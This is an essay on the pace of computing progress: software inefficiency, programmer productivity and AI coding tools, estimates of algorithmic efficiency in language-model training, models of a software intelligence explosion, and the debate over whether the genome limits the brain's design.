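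The Python example supports both sides. A critic can say that the program wastes nearly all of the computer's capacity. A defender can answer that anyone who rewrites the program can have a 54,000-fold gain now. That is almost 16 doublings, which would take hardware more than thirty years at one doubling every two years.

But a programmer can recover this waste only once. The fastest version already reaches 42 per cent of the chip's peak speed, so it could run at most 2.4 times faster on that machine. It's slightly faster than Intel's own library for the same task, which takes 0.41 seconds. Leiserson and colleagues predict in the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* that gains of this kind will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns, and such gains would not follow an exponential curve.

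Few real programs waste this much, either. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls Python completely unsuited to the problem and warns that the comparison gives exaggerated results. A working Python programmer would call a library like Intel's and get the answer in under a second. AI developers already run their matrix multiplications on expertly tuned code, so further tuning could not speed them up by anywhere near a factor of 54,000.

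Programmers also have good reasons to accept slow code. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture on the same example, Leiserson (2018) calls performance "the currency of computing", which programmers trade for other things they want, such as correctness, clarity and ease of testing. The Python version is a few lines that a beginner can check. The fastest version takes an expert to write, and some of the work must be redone for a different processor. When computing is cheap and programmers are expensive, slow code can be the sensible choice. The dispute is also about how much programmers have gained in exchange.

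### Brooks and Kurzweil on productivity

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, argued that programmers' productivity could never improve as fast as hardware. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided programming into essential and accidental work. Essential work is deciding exactly what the program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental work is everything else that the available tools happen to require, such as expressing the design in a programming language and waiting for a slow computer.

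Suppose a share *a* of programmers' time goes on accidental work. A perfect tool that reduced this work to nothing would multiply their output by

**1 / (1 − a)**

If half the work is accidental, a tool that eliminates all of that half doubles output. A tenfold gain requires nine-tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks thought that the share had already fallen well below that. High-level languages had raised productivity at least fivefold by sparing programmers the details of the machine, but that gain could happen only once. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, and that there would never be "twofold gains every two years" in software.

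He gave several reasons why the essential part is hard. A large program has few repeated parts, so making it bigger means adding new parts that interact with the old ones. It has to fit other people's systems and rules, which are often arbitrary. And clients usually don't know what they want until they have tried a version of the program.

Kurzweil claimed much more progress, citing speech recognition software. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and required pauses between words. In 2001, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech.

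These improvements were real, and Lanier had conceded that speech recognition was getting better, but they didn't come from progress in software alone. If the price-performance of processors doubled every year, as Kurzweil believed, it rose about 65,000-fold over those sixteen years, and the 2001 program needed the faster processors. The price also depends on the number of buyers. A company spends nearly all its money on writing a program and almost nothing on copying it, so with a hundred times as many customers it could charge a hundredth of the price without any technical progress. Brooks considered this spreading of costs the most important long-run trend in software.

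For programmers' output, Kurzweil relied on his own forty years of experience. Three or four people at his companies could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, the work fell from at least 144 person-months to about 10, a 14-fold gain. At that rate, output doubles every six and a half years, close to his published estimate of six.

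This is one employer's recollection of projects he judged comparable, so it is weak evidence. It doesn't contradict Brooks, though. Doubling every six years gives a 3.2-fold gain per decade, well short of the tenfold improvement that Brooks ruled out, and Brooks expected steady effort to bring a tenfold improvement eventually. Both men thought that productivity was growing and that hardware was improving much faster.

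Kurzweil credited much of the gain to better tools and libraries of ready-made code. Libraries save programmers from writing the same thing twice, but they also bring in functions that the program never uses. The simple product with 1,600 borrowed pieces was quick to write because it reused so much code, which also made it bloated.

### AI coding tools

Brooks considered AI as a possible way to raise productivity and rejected it. He argued that speech recognition would not help much because "deciding what to say" is harder than saying it. He was also sceptical of programs that would write other programs from a description of the problem. Such programs worked for a few well-understood tasks such as sorting, but he found it hard to imagine how anyone could extend the approach to ordinary software. He was wrong on this point, since AI coding tools now write ordinary programs from descriptions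 in plain English. It is harder to establish whether these tools have made programmers much more productive.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. People are evidently poor judges of their own productivity, which is another reason for caution about Kurzweil's recollections.

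The slowdown did not last. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help most, which made the trial hard to run and probably made both estimates too low.

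Brooks's argument implies that if AI lets programmers write code much faster, the supply of finished software will grow by less. If writing code is a third of the work behind a new release, AI makes it three times faster, and everything else takes as long as before, each release takes seven-ninths of the original time. Programmers can then produce about 29 per cent more releases. Even a tool that wrote code instantly would allow only 50 per cent more. The remaining work is mostly what Brooks called essential, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works.

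The amount of code is also a poor measure of how much useful software programmers produce. A programmer can split one change into three and seem to have done more. Code that nobody needed still has to be tested and kept secure, and users have limited time for new programs. Lanier wrote in 2000 that many causes of bad software are systemic and might arise "even if non-human agents were writing the code".

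AI may speed up the essential work, in which case Brooks's limit would no longer hold. Brooks recommended building quick prototypes so that clients could find out what they wanted, and AI makes prototypes much easier to build. It could also reduce bloat. Programmers accept slow code because rewriting it takes time they don't have, and a tool that could reliably turn the first version of the matrix program into the ninth would save them that time. Either change would show up as more releases and downloads, or faster ordinary programs, rather than as more code.

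## Training language models with less computing

AI developers keep finding ways to train a model of the same quality with fewer operations. These improvements raise A, algorithmic efficiency, in the formula for effective compute, so they affect AI forecasts much more directly than the speed of word processors does. To measure them, researchers choose a level of performance, find how much computing each year's methods need to reach it, and take the ratio. If the methods of 2023 needed 9 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a given score and those of 2024 need 3 × 10^20, algorithmic efficiency has tripled in a year.

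### Fitting a scaling law

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A loss of 5.3 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 means about 1 in 80. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing. Researchers therefore train models of several sizes and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

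**L = L₀ + k / C^α**

Here L is the loss and C is the number of FLOP used in training. L₀ is a floor on the loss, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants k and α describe the training method. For a modern design, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set L₀ at 1.9 and found that k was 86.2 and α was 0.093. Because α is so small, ten times the computing closes only about a fifth of the gap between the loss and its floor, and halving the gap takes about 1,700 times as much. A new method that lowers the loss slightly can therefore save a great deal of computing.

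Researchers can plot loss against training FLOP for each method and read off the FLOP it needs to reach a chosen loss. But rerunning old methods at full size would cost too much, so most estimates rely on published results. Researchers collect the scores, release dates and training FLOP of past models, then fit a formula in which the computing needed for a given score falls by a constant factor each year.

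In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell faster, by a factor of about three a year, or by half about every eight months.

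### Why the estimates disagree

Later estimates are mostly higher, and all are very uncertain. Ho, who led the 2024 study and another in 2025, compares them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and adds his own guess. He includes estimates by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed (times) | Range |
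|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 (overall guess 20) | 2–200 |
| Ho's own guess | 10 | 2–50 |

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, gives the range of estimates as 3 to 60 times a year.

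The estimates vary partly because a few unusual models can change the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computing. If training computing fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Ho treats such cases as outliers, but with so few data points it is hard to tell which models should count as outliers.

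The statistical models avoid this problem by making stronger assumptions. Ho's model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

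The highest figures mostly describe catch-up progress, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier because the developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training computing. The implied 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the computing used to train BERT. Distillation would not have helped anyone build the first model at that level, so forecasters should not use catch-up rates to predict when AI will reach a new level.

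In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on several tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked only at open models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can run them. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year. The rate also depends heavily on the score. On a set of difficult science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best-performing group of models and only 1.7 for the weakest.

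*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with Ho's figure from 2024 and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running finished models, not of training them. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on much more data than is most efficient, which takes more training computing to reach the same quality.

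None of the estimates fully counts post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Companies publish little about the computing they use for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that recent improvements come increasingly from this stage. Ho and a co-author estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times more initial training, although these models also cost much more to run.

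Any single number from this table would be hard to defend, but most of the evidence fits a severalfold gain each year. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after the same amount of training computing, which implies a twofold to fivefold gain each year.

### Small improvements and the move to Transformers

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as the high estimates suggest, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that could explain gains of this size.

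The researchers began with ablation experiments, which remove one improvement at a time. In a small modern model with 3.6 million weights, they replaced a single component with its older equivalent and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer way of marking each token's position made training 1.44 times as efficient. Moving the step that keeps numbers inside the network within a steady range made it 1.87 times as efficient, and a newer formula for the artificial neurons made it 1.17 times. Different schedules for adjusting the size of each learning step made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

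These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four components gives a predicted 3.4-fold gain, but reversing all four at once showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Testing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each has improved.

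The largest gain came from replacing the model's whole design. Until 2017 most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier tokens. Transformers, which replaced them, can relate every token in a passage directly to the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a series of sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as the modern Transformer, and to reach a loss of 4.4 it needed 26 times as much.

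The advantage grows because the two designs have different exponents, 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting their losses equal and solving for the computing each needs gives

**Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39**

where C is the computing used to train the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the paper takes as the frontier in 2025, the fitted curves put the advantage at roughly 10,000. (The largest training runs are now far bigger than that.) The smaller improvements since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, which was already 0.089 for an early version of the Transformer.

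Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing the computing differently between model size and training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more computing to use most of the increase on larger models. For 100 times the computing, their rule made the model 29 times larger and the data only 3.5 times larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by ten times each in this case. The two rules do about equally well at 10^20 operations, but at 2 × 10^23 the Chinchilla rule is nearly ten times as efficient.

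Gundlach and colleagues estimate that frontier training in 2025 was 21,400 times as efficient as training an LSTM would have been. Replacing the LSTM with the early Transformer accounts for a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10. These two changes, which depend on scale, account for 91 per cent of the gain when it is counted in doublings. Everything else they counted contributes a combined factor of less than 3. That includes a doubling, taken from other studies, for "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. For 2012 to 2023 the total gain is a factor of 6,930, about a third of the 22,000 implied by Ho's 2024 study. Better data and other improvements that Gundlach's team did not test could explain the difference.

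Algorithms improved much more slowly for small models. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that ten years of better algorithms brought a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain, or five doublings, that they credit to Moore's Law. At the frontier, the estimated gain from algorithms is 22,000-fold, or more than fourteen doublings. A student with a tiny budget thus gained slightly more from hardware, while the largest developers seem to have gained far more from software. The student's comparison is close, however, because the price-performance of GPUs doubled every 2.1 to 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, which would give a 17- to 28-fold gain in a decade.

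Older algorithms behave similarly, since a better sorting method saves more time on a longer list. But when an improvement depends on scale, measured progress can continue after invention stops. Suppose that developers train the same modern Transformer with more computing each year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

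### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues trained only tiny models and extended the curves across at least five powers of ten to get the frontier figures, so a small error in an exponent has a large effect. In a sensitivity test with a central estimate of 3,360 for 2012 to 2023, they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have done badly partly because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and little time on scaling LSTMs.

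Earlier studies disagree about whether Transformers benefit more from scale. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between the exponents of several designs, including one that mixed LSTM and Transformer parts. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers for speech improved faster with scale than LSTMs. The exact factor of 846 is therefore very uncertain. The claim that Transformers benefit more from scale has better support, because their advantage already grew from sixfold to 26-fold within a narrow range of small models.

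Some gains that the paper treats as constant may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the benefit of mixture-of-experts models at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP or 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, rather than 2-fold. The studies disagree widely, but both found that the benefit grew with the size of the training run.

### Software progress if computing stops growing

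Forecasters usually extrapolate A separately from S × H, which assumes that programmers will keep improving efficiency at the same rate whatever happens to chips and budgets. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the past growth in A came from growth in S × H. Such forecasts would still get the total right while computing keeps growing at its old rate, even though they credit part of the gain to the wrong factor. If computing slowed down, they would be too high, because A would slow down too.

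Forethought uses the paper's curves to estimate the size of this effect. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers have already made. Without another invention of that importance, software progress on fixed computing would be much slower still.

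A halt in chip progress would not have this effect immediately. The size of a training run depends on both spending and price-performance, and spending has grown faster in recent years. Developers could keep making their runs larger, and getting the gains that depend on scale, until they ran out of money or electricity.

Gains from better training data may also depend less on scale. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a test of this idea that combined the best-known public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, then scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while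 the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient.

The two gains overlapped, as the components had in the ablation experiments, so moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest made training about 15 times as efficient rather than 44 times. This is an improvement of 57 per cent a year, or a doubling every 18 months, on a fixed amount of computing. Software can evidently improve about as fast as AI chips do, even when training runs do not grow.

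Better training data may not keep reducing the computing needed to train language models for long. Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same scrape of the web, and filtering can only improve a fixed stock of text so much. Large models may also benefit less from careful selection, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Developers can make synthetic data with existing models, but the experiment did not test how much that helps.

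Computing also limits which inventions researchers can find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a group at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A company whose computing had stopped growing could still run small experiments, but it would have trouble telling which ideas would work in large ones.

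### AI systems that do the research

Software might still improve quickly on fixed hardware if AI systems took over the research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they would improve the software further. Forecasters call the fast version of this process a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models it with total computing held constant. In the model, research labour grows in proportion to the level of software, while the computing for experiments stays the same.

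Whether such progress speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores the limit on experiments, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it. Each doubling therefore takes

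**2^(1/r) / 2**

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each takes about 0.7 times as long and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is one-half, each takes twice as long as the last and progress fades.

Progress can therefore accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of chip density took about 14 per cent more research than the last, well below the 100 per cent more that AI researchers could supply in this model. But the chip industry had to hire its extra researchers, whereas here the software provides them.

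Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Many assume that software improved threefold a year, and substituting Ho's guess of tenfold would raise r considerably. But these estimates also attribute to researchers gains that partly came from larger training runs, and correcting that would lower r. Ho expects shortages of computing to prevent an explosion, but he sees about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

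Forethought points out that scale-dependence could also favour an explosion. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, AI researchers working with 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that do not work at 10^27. This is possible, but hardware would have to grow 100,000-fold first, so these improvements would contribute little if chips soon stop improving.

Improving the data may be more practical. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that automated researchers could find many improvements of the kind made to training data in the past by training models on different selections of data and keeping the best. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

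*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI is speeding up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration. It follows the effect of an improvement around each feedback loop. Suppose that a 10 per cent improvement in AI makes research 5 per cent more productive, and that this in turn makes AI 4 per cent better. The next round adds 1.6 per cent and the one after that 0.64 per cent, so the effect shrinks towards zero. The loop sustains itself only if each round adds at least as much as the last.

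Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to be self-reinforcing, though it appears to be strengthening. They also warn that AI could improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without reinforcing itself, for instance when it comes from other sources, and that feedback can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees an acceleration. A forecaster who expects computing to stop growing cannot yet rely on AI researchers to make up for the lost growth.

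## The genome argument about the brain's design

Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution and the environment had refined every neural circuit in the brain individually. Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to hold such a complicated design. A brain grows from a fertilised egg under instructions in the egg's DNA, so he concludes that the brain's initial design, before experience changes it, can't contain more information than the genome. Biologists know how long the genome is, which lets him estimate that limit.

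### How much information the genome holds

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes

**3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 million bytes**

Kurzweil puts the information in the human genome at about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and one sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that removing the repetition leaves only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word takes up.

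Kurzweil's figure has varied since. He gave 12 million bytes in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) and 30 to 100 million in his 2005 book, which *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints in part. PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press report of a 2010 talk in which Kurzweil gave 50 million and assigned half of that to the brain. The brain's half comes to a million lines of computer code at 25 bytes a line.

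Kurzweil describes this as lossless compression, meaning that a computer could restore the original exactly. No lossless program gets close to his figures. The copies of Alu have mutated and now differ at many points, and recording those differences takes up much of the space saved. Programs written specially for DNA shrink the human genome by only about a fifth. Getting down to tens of millions of bytes means discarding DNA that seems to do nothing, which is reasonable but not lossless. Geneticists estimate that natural selection has preserved roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the genome, or 39 to 78 million bytes, so the range in the 2005 book is plausible. The choice between these figures matters little, because a list of the brain's connections would be far longer than even the uncompressed genome.

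### Rules instead of a wiring list

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimated how long such a list would be. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, assumed 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so naming the target of every connection takes

**10¹⁴ × log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes**

That is about 600,000 times the size of the genome. If the genome encoded only a list of targets, it could cover about 170 million connections, fewer than two in every million. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, which would shorten the list. But if each connection had only 100,000 possible targets, each entry would still take 17 bits, and the list would be more than 250,000 times the size of the genome.

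A genome could hold a complete list of the connections in a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing them at nine bits each takes about 8,000 bytes, and the worm's genome holds about 25 million. Zador notes that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

The human genome has to supply rules for wiring instead. A very short rule can determine a great many connections. If every neuron connected to its four nearest neighbours, one sentence would describe the wiring of a brain of any size. Kurzweil thinks the actual rules rely heavily on chance, with neurons first connecting partly at random and experience then strengthening some connections and weakening others. In a letter to the magazine Commentary, he called the brain a "probabilistic fractal", in which simple rules expand into an intricate structure.

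The genome argument answers Allen and Greaves well as far as evolution is concerned. Evolution passes on its refinements through DNA, and there is far too little DNA to record a separate refinement for each circuit. But Allen and Greaves also mentioned the environment, and the size of the genome doesn't limit how far experience can refine a circuit after the rules have built it.

### Myers's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

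Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. A gene typically specifies a chain of amino acids, which folds into a protein. The protein's function depends on the other proteins in the cell, and these depend on neighbouring cells and on the cell's own history. The brain takes shape through interactions among billions of cells, and biologists understood only a tiny fraction of these interactions. Myers concluded that the development of the whole organism is the program and the genome is only the data.

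One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB acts on several other proteins to help control how cells multiply. Researchers discovered these interactions by altering one protein at a time and measuring the effect on others, because they could not have worked them out from RHEB's sequence. Growing a simulated brain from its DNA would require similar results for every protein involved.

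Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although researchers made great progress that year on a step he had listed as unsolved. DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. A protein's shape gives clues to its function but does not reveal everything it does in a living cell.

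Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive a brain from its DNA. He expected engineers to learn how the brain works by studying brains, and to understand its basic principles within two decades, not the one decade Myers had reported. He had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. This reply answers much of Myers's first criticism, which was that development is difficult to simulate.

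In his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) acknowledged the clarification but denied that the genome sets any limit on the brain's complexity. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and games must be simple. Even with a perfect copy of the processor, somebody would still have to write the games.

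The comparison is useful because it identifies where a limit of this kind can fail. Games reach the processor from outside, so the number of transistors has no bearing on how complicated they are. If nothing came from outside, there would be a limit, since anyone could describe the processor's output completely by describing the processor and the program stored in it. The equivalent limit for a brain is

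**length(brain) ≤ length(genome) + length(machinery) + length(inputs)**

where length means the length of the shortest complete description. The machinery is whatever turns DNA into a brain, and the inputs are chance events and everything that reaches the brain from its surroundings. Kurzweil counts only the genome. He can fairly leave out chance, because an engineer who wants a working brain, rather than a copy of a particular person's, can use any random numbers. The machinery and the surroundings are harder to leave out.

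### The machinery that reads the genome

A one-line program that calls Intel's library to multiply two matrices is short only because someone else wrote the library. DNA is compact for a similar reason. The DNA for RHEB's amino acids takes up 138 bytes before compression, and chemistry folds the protein and makes it stick to the right molecules. A programmer simulating the brain on an ordinary computer would have to write code for any such process the simulation needed, so a million lines' worth of DNA is not equivalent to a million lines of software.

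Kurzweil could answer that the machinery adds little to the total, because the laws of physics are short and the genome describes most of the proteins in the cell. But a program containing only the genome and the laws of physics would have to simulate every molecule in a growing embryo, and no foreseeable computer could run it. A practical program needs shortcuts, such as a simple model of each type of neuron. These shortcuts might take fewer bytes than the genome if most of the molecular detail has no effect on thinking, or many more if it does affect thinking. Nobody can tell which until neuroscientists know what the detail does.

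In his reply, Kurzweil also pointed to repetition in the brain's structure. The cerebellum, which helps to control skilled movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers agreed that the cortex contains broad arrays of similar elements, but said each neuron also differs from the others in ways that matter. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella added that each copy of a module has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body. The primary visual cortex is laid out as a grid that corresponds to the field of view, and Novella thought researchers had made the most progress there because it is one of the easiest parts of the brain.

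Kurzweil's own numbers leave plenty of room for such differences. He says the brain has several hundred regions, each organised differently. If 25 million bytes were divided evenly among 500 regions, each would get 50,000 bytes, about as much as 8,000 words of English. Allen and Greaves could therefore drop the claim that evolution refined every circuit and still argue that scientists must study hundreds of separate designs.

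### What comes from experience

Kurzweil limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella answered that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, binocular vision needs both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. So some of what Kurzweil would call design comes from outside the DNA.

There is also good evidence that animals inherit a great deal of their behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of very different lengths and layouts. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Compact wiring rules can therefore produce complicated behaviour without teaching. The evidence is weaker for the abilities that interest AI forecasters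 most, because humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

Engineers wouldn't have to design the experience, since a machine could get it from cameras, microphones and text. But they would need to know how much is enough, and they can't tell that from the genome's length. The amount depends on the learning method. One image system that Zador mentions trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who received one label a second, without sleeping, would need almost four months to receive that many. Children clearly learn to recognise things in some other way, and Zador argues that inherited wiring gives them much of their head start.

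### Short descriptions that are hard to find

Even a complete and correct limit on the length of the brain's design would not show how hard the design is to discover. One of Zador's examples of a short rule is to take the rules of the board game Go and find the network that plays it as well as possible. That sentence specifies a very large network, but a programmer given only the sentence would still have nearly all the work to do. A program that plays Go perfectly could also be short if it tried every possible continuation of the game, but it would take far too long to choose even its first move.

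Trying out programs at random would be hopeless. A program of 25 million bytes contains 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of that length, a number with about 60 million digits. Evolution searched far more efficiently than this because natural selection kept partial successes and built on them. It still needed hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's account, countless quadrillions of animals. He describes evolution as an outer loop of learning, with each animal's lifetime as an inner loop. The genome contains what the outer loop found, but its length does not show how much searching that took. (Some later forecasters use the genome's size as one input to an estimate of what it would cost to train a comparable AI.)

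Shulman and Bostrom, who study the long-term prospects of AI, argue that the evolution of intelligence on Earth is poor evidence that its design was easy to find. Only intelligent beings can ask how they came to exist, so they will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it does so on one suitable planet in a trillion. This weakens a possible defense of Kurzweil, that engineers who can plan ahead should find the design sooner than a blind process did. Shulman and Bostrom also consider ways to repair that defense, such as looking at abilities that evolved independently in several lineages.

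Zador called the genome's small capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that it may be an advantage. Since an animal can pass on only general rules, evolution favours rules that work in many situations. The circuits for vision and hearing, for example, are similar. The human genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times its size. The lungfish also illustrates that a genome's length is only an upper limit and a poor measure of how complicated the brain is.

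In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks. They used a small network to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one, which compressed the description of the large network by several orders of magnitude. Before any training of its own, the large network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one. This supports Kurzweil's view that compact rules can specify a capable network. But even knowing that a short description was possible, the researchers still had to find the rules by training networks on the tasks.

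### Why the argument gives no date

Kurzweil's forecasts never depended on the genome figure. In 2001 he put the genome's useful content at 23 million bytes and expected detailed models of the brain's regions within thirty years. In 2002 he halved the figure to 12 million and expected a detailed model of the brain within twenty-five years. By 2010 he had raised it to 50 million and expected to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. All three forecasts fall between 2027 and 2031, although the largest figure is four times the smallest. He based his optimism about timing on brain scanning, which he said was improving exponentially in speed and cost-effectiveness.

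Myers complained that Kurzweil could as easily have said five years or fifty. To predict when an exponential process will finish, a forecaster needs to know how much has been done, how much remains and how fast the amount done is growing. Myers's example was a penny in the bank, which nobody should expect to become a million dollars in twenty years. It would reach that sum if it doubled every nine months, but at 5 per cent interest it would grow to less than three cents.

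Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the sequencing of the human genome. He recalled that biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it and thought the rest would take centuries. If their output doubled every year, they would finish in a little over thirteen years. Anyone could check their progress by counting base pairs, and the last tenth was about as hard to sequence as the first.

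Novella accepted this example but doubted that brain science resembles it. In some fields each gain is much harder than the last, which can cancel out exponential improvement in the tools. He cited speech recognition, Kurzweil's own speciality, where accuracy had shown diminishing returns by 2010. Nobody had a unit for measuring understanding of the brain, or knew how much there was to understand. If Allen and Greaves were right about the complexity brake, the amount left to explain would also grow as scientists learned more.

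## Mapping and simulating nervous systems

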